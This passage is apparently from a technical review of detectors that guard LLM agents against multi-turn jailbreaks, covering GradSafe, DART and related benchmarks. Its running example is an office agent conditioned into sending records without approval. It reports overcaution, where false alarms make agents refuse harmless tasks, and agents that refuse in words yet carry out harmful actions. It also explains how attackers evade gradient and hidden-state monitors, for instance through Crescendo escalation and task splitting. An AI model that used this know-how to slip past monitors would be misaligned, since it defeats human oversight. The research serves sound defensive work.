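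The test set should contain plenty of normal tool use. Albrethsen and colleagues found that DeepContext raised false alarms on some complex function-calling conversations, apparently because it misclassified technical instructions as malicious code. An agent that looks up records and sends email routinely produces such conversations.

A two-stage arrangement like Anthropic's would suit this agent. A small sequence classifier could score every turn and pass the few per cent of conversations it flags to a language model that reads the full transcript. The classifier's threshold would need to be low enough to catch nearly all the practice attacks, because the second stage only checks conversations that the first one flags. At DeepContext's published settings, the first stage would miss 17% of attacks.

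Albrethsen and colleagues suggest using a rising score to tighten an agent's permissions instead of ending the conversation. If the score crossed the threshold at the third case, the software could require a manager to confirm any record sent during the rest of that conversation.

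## A gradient detector tested on real conversations

Training DeepContext took hundreds of thousands of conversations. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) built the *GradSafe* detector from four example prompts. It relies on the protected model's existing safety training and looks for signs of that training in the model's gradients.

### How GradSafe scores a prompt

The detector attaches "Sure" to a prompt, as if the model had begun to comply. Without changing the model's weights, it then computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that describes how the weights would have to change to make "Sure" a more likely reply.

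Safety training makes "Sure" an unlikely reply to a harmful request. Making it likely would mean undoing some of that training, which requires similar changes to certain weights whatever the harmful request is about. Harmless requests call for different changes. GradSafe therefore compares each new gradient with a stored one, averaged over known unsafe prompts:

score(x) = cos(g(x), u) = g(x)·u / (‖g(x)‖ ‖u‖)

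Here g(x) is the gradient for prompt x and u is the stored unsafe gradient. The numerator is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. This cosine similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In a model with only two weights and u = (4, 3), a gradient of (3, 4) scores 24/25 = 0.96 and a gradient of (3, −4) scores 0.

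Most of a real model's weights have little to do with safety. Xie and colleagues split the weight matrices of Llama-2 7B into about 2.5 million rows and columns and computed gradients for two safe and two unsafe prompts. They kept the rows and columns where the average cosine with u was more than 1 higher for the unsafe prompts than for the safe ones, which left 12% of the rows and 3.5% of the columns. The final score is the average cosine over those rows and columns, and a score above 0.25 counts as unsafe.

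On XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones meant to expose overcautious models, GradSafe caught 95% of the unsafe prompts. Its published precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

Xie and colleagues also varied the opening word and the model, and measured average precision across all thresholds. "Sure" scored 0.94 and "I'm sorry" scored 0.91, but a neutral "I" scored only 0.69. On a version of Llama-2 without safety training, the method scored 0.57, compared with about 0.44 for guessing. We can therefore expect GradSafe to detect only the kinds of requests that the model has learned to refuse.

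### From one prompt to a conversation

Those tests used single prompts. Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied the same score to conversations with Llama 3.1 8B. (Minghong Fang worked on both papers.) Their scanner discards the assistant's replies and slides a window over the user's messages. It scores each window as a single prompt and keeps the highest result:

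conversation score = the maximum, over every message t, of score(messages t − W + 1 to t)

W is the number of messages in the window. With W = 1, the scanner scores each message alone. The researchers also tried an accumulated version, which joins all the user's messages and scores them once. The scanner needs one gradient computation per message and could run before the model replies, in time to stop an agent from acting.

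The main attack set was MHJ, the 537 conversations by human testers described earlier. The researchers also ran Crescendo, the method of gradual escalation, on 200 harmful objectives. It succeeded on 149, and the other 51 runs crashed when the attacking model's prompt grew too long.

Sheta and colleagues used two sources of harmless conversations. The first was 183 conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written about cooking, travel, hobbies and similar subjects. The second was a sample of 2,000 from *WildChat*, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations. Sheta and colleagues chose the sample to match the number of turns in the human attacks.

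### Synthetic and real harmless conversations

With windows of three messages, the detector separated the human attacks from the synthetic conversations with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC fell to 0.76 for separating the same attacks from the WildChat conversations.

The threshold transferred even worse. The threshold with the best F1 on the synthetic test flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations but 90.9% of the real ones.

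Conversation length explains part of the gap. The synthetic conversations were mostly two turns long, while the attacks averaged more than five user messages. Because the scanner keeps the highest score, each extra message adds another chance of crossing the threshold. If each harmless message had an independent 5% chance of crossing it, a two-message conversation would trigger a false alarm about 10% of the time and a seven-message one about 30% of the time. The detector's results on the synthetic test therefore partly reflected the difference in length. Attacks also made up three-quarters of that test, which favours a low threshold because F1 then gains more from catching extra attacks than it loses from false alarms.

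The rest of the gap probably comes from what the conversations contain. Real users write role-play, ask about sensitive subjects and paste in text that looks like an attack. In a manual check, Sheta and colleagues also found that some WildChat conversations were not harmless and contained jailbreak templates, which they kept as part of real traffic.

Mislabelled conversations can't explain a rate of 90%, though. Zhao and colleagues ran two automatic filters over all of WildChat, and 10.5% of user turns were flagged as toxic by at least one filter. Even if those turns were scattered at random, fewer than half of all six-message conversations would contain a flagged turn.

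Detectors that use hidden states have the same problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on the hidden states of four models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher on test prompts from the training datasets than on prompts from datasets held out of training. Another classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, so a detector can do well by recognising the source instead of the attack.

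### Why single messages worked best

On Llama, the detector got worse as it read more of the conversation. The table compares attacks with the WildChat sample. The catch rates are for a threshold that flags 10% of the harmless conversations.

| Messages scored together | Human attacks, Llama (AUROC) | Human attacks, Llama (catch rate, %) | Crescendo, Llama (AUROC) | Human attacks, Qwen (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
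| One | 0.81 | 50.8 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Two | 0.79 | 42.3 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Three | 0.76 | 40.0 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| All | 0.74 | 32.0 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline in the human attacks' scores to dilution. A window that joins an unsafe message to harmless ones produces a gradient that reflects all of them, and the harmless text pulls it away from the unsafe direction. As a simplified illustration, suppose that the unsafe message contributes a gradient of length 1 exactly along u, and that each harmless message adds one of length 1 at right angles to u and to the others. The cosine is then 1/√(1 + k) with k harmless messages. It falls from 1 to 0.58 with two of them and to 0.38 with six. (Real gradients don't simply add up like this, because the model processes the whole text at once.)

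The pattern held for all six attack tactics with enough examples to compare. It also held for conversations of seven or more user messages, where scoring single messages gave an AUROC of 0.86 and the accumulated version gave 0.74. The researchers didn't measure how much each message contributed to a window's gradient, so dilution remains an inference from these results. They tried to correct for dilution by subtracting a score for the surrounding context, by removing directions typical of harmless conversations, and by building the unsafe reference from multi-turn attacks. All three attempts did worse than the plain scanner.

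Tests of other detectors make dilution more plausible. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When they placed such a request in a very long prompt full of code, a probe that averaged over the whole text missed 99% of the attacks. A probe that averaged over windows of ten tokens and kept the highest result missed 3%, and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Keeping the maximum can also cause many false alarms, as one version that took the highest-scoring individual tokens flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

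Dilution can also affect a language model that reads a log. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes a detector that missed attacks when it read an agent's full log, even though the log fit easily in its context window. The detector caught more attacks when software first selected a small part of the log.

More context does help when no single message contains the evidence. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested a text detector on attacks that used word-substitution ciphers and spread the instructions over several turns. The detector classified more conversations correctly when it read all the user's messages so far than when it read only the latest. They had tuned it on complete prompts, so isolated fragments were unfamiliar input. GradSafe's reference prompts are also complete requests, but many of the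 human attacks evidently contain at least one message that resembles such a request on its own.

### Crescendo and Qwen

Successful Crescendo attacks scored no higher than ordinary conversations when the scanner read single messages, and lower when it read windows of three messages. The attacker's questions are polite and often framed as history or fiction, and the harmful detail appears in the model's replies, which the scanner discards. Llama Guard 3, also limited to user messages, did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.15 on windows of three.

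The comparison was somewhat unfair to the detector. The successful Crescendo conversations averaged about three user messages, while 63% of the WildChat sample was longer, so the harmless conversations had more windows that could score high. The crashed runs may also have been the longest. But the accumulated version scores every conversation once, and its AUROC was still only 0.32, so the number of windows can't fully explain the poor result.

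Flagging low scores instead of high ones, as an AUROC below 0.5 might suggest, would catch some Crescendo attacks but miss most of the human attacks and flag the blandest users.

The researchers repeated the test with the human attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after building a new unsafe reference for that model. Separation was close to chance, and the accumulated version had the highest AUROC, at 0.59. I would not read much into the reversed order, because the confidence intervals for single messages and accumulated text overlap. At a 10% false-alarm rate, single messages caught 14.5% of attacks, while accumulated text caught 9.7%, no better than random flagging. There was so little signal to dilute that small differences between the versions may reflect incidental features of the text.

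It is unclear why the signal nearly disappeared on Qwen. Sheta and colleagues suggest that safety training may have shaped this model's gradients differently. The comparison method may also be a cause. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, compared the sizes of gradient components and ignored their signs. Their detector worked on the same Qwen model, though only on the single prompts of XSTest.

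### Scoring the office agent

Both tests measure how well a score separates fixed sets of conversations, and neither includes an attacker who knows about the detector. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that such an attacker, using single prompts, could cut GradSafe's catch rate to 12% on Llama-2-7B and to zero on Vicuna-7B. GradSafe's false-alarm rate also rose from 4% to 9% when they replaced ordinary harmless prompts with harmless prompts that contained alarming words.

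The office attacker could probably evade GradSafe without knowing anything about it. Nothing in a model's general safety training makes "Sure" an unlikely reply to praise for a past case or to a routine request, so there is no reason to expect GradSafe to score any of the seven messages highly. Joining them into a longer window would not change that.

The operator could build a new unsafe reference from requests to send a record without approval. But the method failed on a model without safety training, so it may also fail on a rule that appears only in the agent's instructions. Fine-tuning the agent to require approval might create a usable gradient, which the operator could check before relying on it. These steps all require access to the model's weights, so an operator who rents a closed model can't compute the score.

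Even with a suitable reference, the threshold would have to come from real employees' conversations, including many about sending records. It should also rise with the number of messages, because each message adds another chance of a high score. The detector would still need much work, because with the best catch rate on Llama, only about one flag in 200 would be correct if one conversation in 1,000 were an attack.

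The window is harder to choose in advance. A single case might be enough if the new reference responds to missing approval, but a weaker reference might need several cases together. Instead of joining messages, the software could score each one separately and keep a running total, corrected for harmless drift, so that repeated weak evidence adds up. The total would still leave out the agent's six acknowledgements, which are the most direct evidence that the conditioning is working.

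## Tracking an agent's hidden states across turns

GradSafe's scanner discards the agent's replies, but the agent's hidden state reflects everything in the context, including those replies and any tool results. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DART, a detector that measures how far each new piece of context moves this state in a direction associated with unsafe behaviour. DART adds up these movements and intervenes before the agent's next action if the total passes a threshold. *NeuroFilter* (2026) had already used changes in the hidden state between turns to look for multi-turn attacks.

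Bigelow and colleagues argue that examples shift a model's belief before they change its output. If so, a detector that tracks hidden states could raise an alarm before the agent's first bad action.

### Adding up the changes

DART divides the context into segments. Each segment is a new user message, tool result or other input, together with whatever the agent wrote since the previous one. Let h₀ be the hidden state after the system's instructions alone, and hᵢ₊₁ the state after segment i. The change that segment i causes is

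δᵢ = hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ

DART scores this change by projecting it on a direction u, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state:

rᵢ = δᵢ · u

The score is positive when the segment moves the state towards the unsafe side. Wang and colleagues get an initial estimate of the direction by averaging the changes in 30 harmful runs and subtracting the average change in 30 harmless ones.

The running total after segment t is

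Aₜ = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ = (h₁ − h₀ + h₂ − h₁ + … + hₜ₊₁ − hₜ) · u

Every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, leaving

Aₜ = (hₜ₊₁ − h₀) · u

The total is therefore the displacement along u since the start of the run. Several small steps count as much as one large step that ends in the same place.

DART therefore also stores no evidence beyond what the model's current state contains. If later harmless turns move the state back, the total falls again, so the software has to act when the total first crosses the threshold or record that it did.

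Wang and colleagues used separate harmless runs to set the threshold so that 10% of those runs would exceed it. They had only 40 calibration runs, so at most about four lay above the threshold, and the false-alarm rates in their tests ranged from 0% to 28%.

### How harmless steps hide an attack

A direction can separate harmful steps from harmless ones even if the harmless ones don't score zero. If every harmless step scores +0.2, twenty of them add up to 4, so the threshold has to be above 4 to let a harmless run of that length pass. A single attack step that scores +3 early in another run then raises no alarm, although its score is fifteen times that of a harmless step.

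The drift can also be negative. If each harmless step scores −1, the total is −1 after the first step and −5 after the fifth. An attack step of +3 then raises it only to −2, still below its value after the first step. This happened on ASEval, one of the two benchmarks in the study, where the average harmless step scored −12.7 with Qwen3-8B. The total peaked at the opening segment in 17% to 100% of harmful runs, depending on the model.

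Some of this drift comes from ordinary tool use. Wang and colleagues found that the average harmless change mostly tracked a segment's position in the run. The main variations around that average separated tool results from user messages, and one tool from another. Segment length explained little.

The subject of a conversation can also move a model away from its usual assistant persona, even with no attacker involved. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in simulated conversations about therapy and philosophy.

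### Correcting for drift

The correction changes the direction before deployment and adds no work at run time. If w is the first version of the direction and m is the average harmless change scaled to length 1, the first step is

u = w − (w · m)m

This removes the part of w that points along m, so the average harmless step now scores zero.

For example, suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, and changes on average by (0.5, 0) in a harmless step and (1, 2) in an attack step. Subtracting the harmless change from the attack change gives w = (0.5, 2). A harmless step then scores 0.25 and an attack step 4.5, so twenty harmless steps add up to 5, more than one attack step. The correction sets the first coordinate of w to zero, which gives u = (0, 2). Harmless steps then score 0 and the attack step scores 4.

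Individual harmless changes still vary around their average, and these variations can also add up. The second step therefore removes the directions in which they vary most, one at a time, by the same kind of subtraction.

Removing the average and removing directions of variation are both necessary. On ASEval with Qwen3-8B, the uncorrected total had an AUROC of 0.71. Removing only the average raised it to 0.75, with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Also removing one direction of variation raised the AUROC to 0.91 and eliminated the false alarms. The final version removes 16 of the 4,096 directions in the model's hidden state and has an AUROC of 0.96.

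Correcting the direction improved results by removing the harmless changes that built up in the total. It did not improve the classification of individual segments, where the AUROC stayed at about 0.7.

The simpler running total in *SafeDream* also keeps a long harmless opening from burying an attack, but it doesn't remove the variation between tools.

Adding up scores only helps if the individual steps carry some signal. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested such a running total on text scores. The total caught 12% of successful attacks, because the individual messages looked polite and harmless, and it flagged 15% of harmless conversations.

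### Two benchmarks

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafer in Many Turns*, built the first benchmark, MT-AgentRisk. They took 365 harmful tasks for agents with tools such as a terminal, a database and a web browser, and had a language model spread each task over an average of 3.19 user messages. The model split about 30% of the tasks into smaller ones that look harmless, and kept the rest whole but disguised them. Spreading out the tasks raised the share that agents completed by 16 percentage points on average. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, inserting unrelated tasks between the original messages raised that share further, so routine work in the middle of a conversation doesn't necessarily protect an agent.

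*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts from harmless conversations with an agent and inserts harmful steps into messages or tool results. It has 1,512 such cases and 742 harmless ones. Attacks spread over several turns triggered the intended harm more often (51.3%) than those in a single user message (40.9%) or a single tool result (13.6%). In the runs that Wang and colleagues used, an average of 1.8 of 6.7 segments contained an injection, so the attack has less effect on the total than in MT-AgentRisk, where every turn advances the harmful task.

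The next table compares DART with and without the drift correction on six open models, using 40 harmful and 40 harmless runs for each model on each benchmark.

| Model | ASEval catch rate, uncorrected (%) | ASEval catch rate, corrected (%) | MT-AgentRisk false alarms, uncorrected (%) | MT-AgentRisk false alarms, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 75 | 12 | 5 |
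| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 40 | 60 | 28 | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 85 | 35 | 17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10 | 78 | 30 | 17 |

On MT-AgentRisk, DART caught every attack with or without the correction, so only the false alarm rate changed. It averaged 12% with the correction. On ASEval, the corrected version raised no false alarms on any model, though with 40 clean runs the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

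In 13 to 16% of the flagged harmful runs on ASEval, the total crossed the threshold before the first injected segment, so those catches were partly luck. At that rate, if a model catches 78% of attacks, only about two-thirds of attacks trigger an alarm at or after the injection.

### What the success rates measure

When DART raises an alarm, it adds a reminder to the context and the agent reconsiders its next action. This cut the average attack success rate on MT-AgentRisk from 84% to 25%. The share of harmless runs that ended without a refusal also fell, from 93% to 85%, because a false alarm can lead the agent to refuse a harmless task. On ASEval, attack success fell from 97% to 52%, with no drop in the share of harmless runs that ended without a refusal.

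ToolShield, Li and colleagues' defence, cut attack success on MT-AgentRisk only to 55% in the same test. It has the agent try out a new tool in an isolated environment, including in harmful ways, and write safety notes based on the results. The notes stay in the agent's context permanently. ToolShield reduced usefulness less than DART did, with 91% of harmless runs ending without a refusal, and it needs no access to the model's internals. In Li and colleagues' own tests, which counted completed tasks, the notes cut attack success on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 72% to 22%.

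Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent's final reply doesn't refuse. This is a reasonable measure for MT-AgentRisk, where the whole task is harmful, although it also counts runs that failed for technical reasons. It suits ASEval much less well, because a run would count as a successful attack even if the agent ignored the injected instruction and finished the legitimate part of the task. This may explain why the attack success rate without a defence was as high as 97%.

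Ma and colleagues judge the agent's actions instead, because an agent can refuse in words and still do the harmful thing. By their measure, attacks designed for agents succeeded at least once in three runs 47.4% of the time, averaged over eleven other models. The drop from 97% to 52% therefore shows how often DART made the agent refuse, but is weaker evidence of how much harm it prevented.

### Naming a step and adding a reminder

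DART's total is a sum of scores, so the largest rᵢ identifies the segment that contributed most. On ASEval, that segment was an injected one 78 to 83% of the time on five of the six models, compared with 22 to 30% for a random choice. MT-AgentRisk has no single correct segment to compare with, because the harm is spread over all the turns.

The reminder quotes that segment. It warns the agent that the requests are building towards an unsafe outcome, and tells it not to carry out that step or the wider task.

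A detected attack can still succeed, since the agent may carry on despite the reminder. DART detected every attack on MT-AgentRisk, so all the remaining successes there happened this way. The reminder cut the attack success rate to zero on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, but only to 50% on Qwen3-14B and 53% on Qwen3-32B.

The reminder sometimes makes attacks more likely to succeed. In one test, where a tool result contained an instruction to steal data, the reminder raised attack success on Qwen3-8B from 33% to 87%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to weaker models treating the quoted instruction as their latest order. On MT-AgentRisk, a warning without the quote worked better for Qwen3-8B, while three larger Qwen models did better with the quote.

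The researchers also tried stronger responses on flagged runs with injected tool results. Replacing the suspicious segment with a placeholder kept attack success at 9% or below on every model. Stopping the agent cut attack success to zero, but the agent then completed the user's task in at most 24% of those runs, compared with 37 to 71% after a reminder. A placeholder does little against a task split across user messages, because the remaining messages still carry the attack.

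### Speed and access

On a desktop computer, DART took 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, while the Qwen3-8B agent took 3.9 seconds per step. DART spent most of its time rereading the context, so a version built into the agent's own software would add almost no time. Another defence, *Speculative Safety Honeypot*, uses small language models to simulate what the agent might do next. An approximate version took about 6.7 seconds per step on the same machine. Wang and colleagues suggest using DART to decide when such a simulation is worth running.

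As with GradSafe, an operator who rents a closed model usually can't run DART, so the developer would have to. Kramár and colleagues warn that long and multi-turn inputs are difficult for their Gemini detectors, which also read hidden states. An operator without access to hidden states could try a detector that reads the agent's visible record. *DriftNet* (2026) identified exactly the injected steps in 98.7% of attacked runs, but all the runs were synthetic and came from a single generator.

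Each model also needs its own direction, because hidden states differ in size and meaning between models. The drift correction depends on the deployment, since it removes the variation caused by the tools in the harmless sample. An operator who adds a tool should at least check that harmless runs still average close to zero.

A detector can fail even when its direction was fitted to the right model. On ActorBreaker, a set of five-turn conversations without tools, the uncorrected detector caught at least 92% of successful attacks on five models but only 14% on Qwen3-30B-A3B. On ASEval, its catch rate was highest for that same model, so an operator can't assume that good results on one kind of attack will carry over to another.

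### Would the direction respond to examples?

None of these benchmarks tests repeated examples of bad behaviour. The closest evidence comes from *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, which reports that the hidden state shifts steadily as harmful examples accumulate. A running total could in principle track this shift.

The agent's hidden state moved towards the region where the model represents harmless requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the same tendency in Crescendo conversations. A direction fitted to openly harmful requests could therefore give a conditioning attack a lower score as the conversation goes on. To avoid this, the operator would need to fit the direction to conversations that contain the conditioning.

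The direction may also respond to the wrong feature. In one test, a direction fitted to injected instructions flagged 100% of malicious instructions and 98% of harmless ones presented in the same way, so it was mainly detecting that someone had inserted an instruction. When the unsafe act was the agent's own choice, such as sharing a confidential file with an outsider, AUROC was at most 0.71.

The office agent's final email resembles that last case because nobody injects an instruction and sending a record is part of the agent's job. DART can help only if it responds to the six cases before the agent chooses to send anything.

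### Fitting DART to the office agent

The operator could fit the direction to the same pairs of approved and unapproved cases that a trained classifier would need. The harmless conversations used for the drift correction should also vary in length and include the agent's everyday lookups and emails.

Suppose that, after the correction, each unapproved case scores +0.5 and the threshold is 2.3. The total reaches 2.5 at the fifth case, two messages before the real request. From the second case on, each segment also includes the agent's acknowledgement of the previous case. (These figures are invented, and diminishing returns might make the later cases score less than the earlier ones.)

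The drift correction could weaken this signal. The average harmless change mostly reflects position in the run, and conditioning also grows as the run goes on. If the two changes overlap in the hidden state, removing the drift also removes part of the conditioning signal. The operator should compare the scores of the practice attacks before and after the correction, and remove fewer directions if the attacks are no longer detectable afterward.

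Naming the step that contributed most helps little here, because the six cases contribute about equally. Quoting one of them would also add another copy of the bad example to the context. A reminder that restates the approval rule avoids this.

DART as published adds only one reminder per run. If it added the reminder at the fifth case, a sixth case would follow before the real request, so the operator should repeat the reminder just before any record goes out. The operator should not rely on the agent to obey it. A crossing at the fifth case could also switch on the software check for a manager's approval, which would work even if the agent ignored the reminder.
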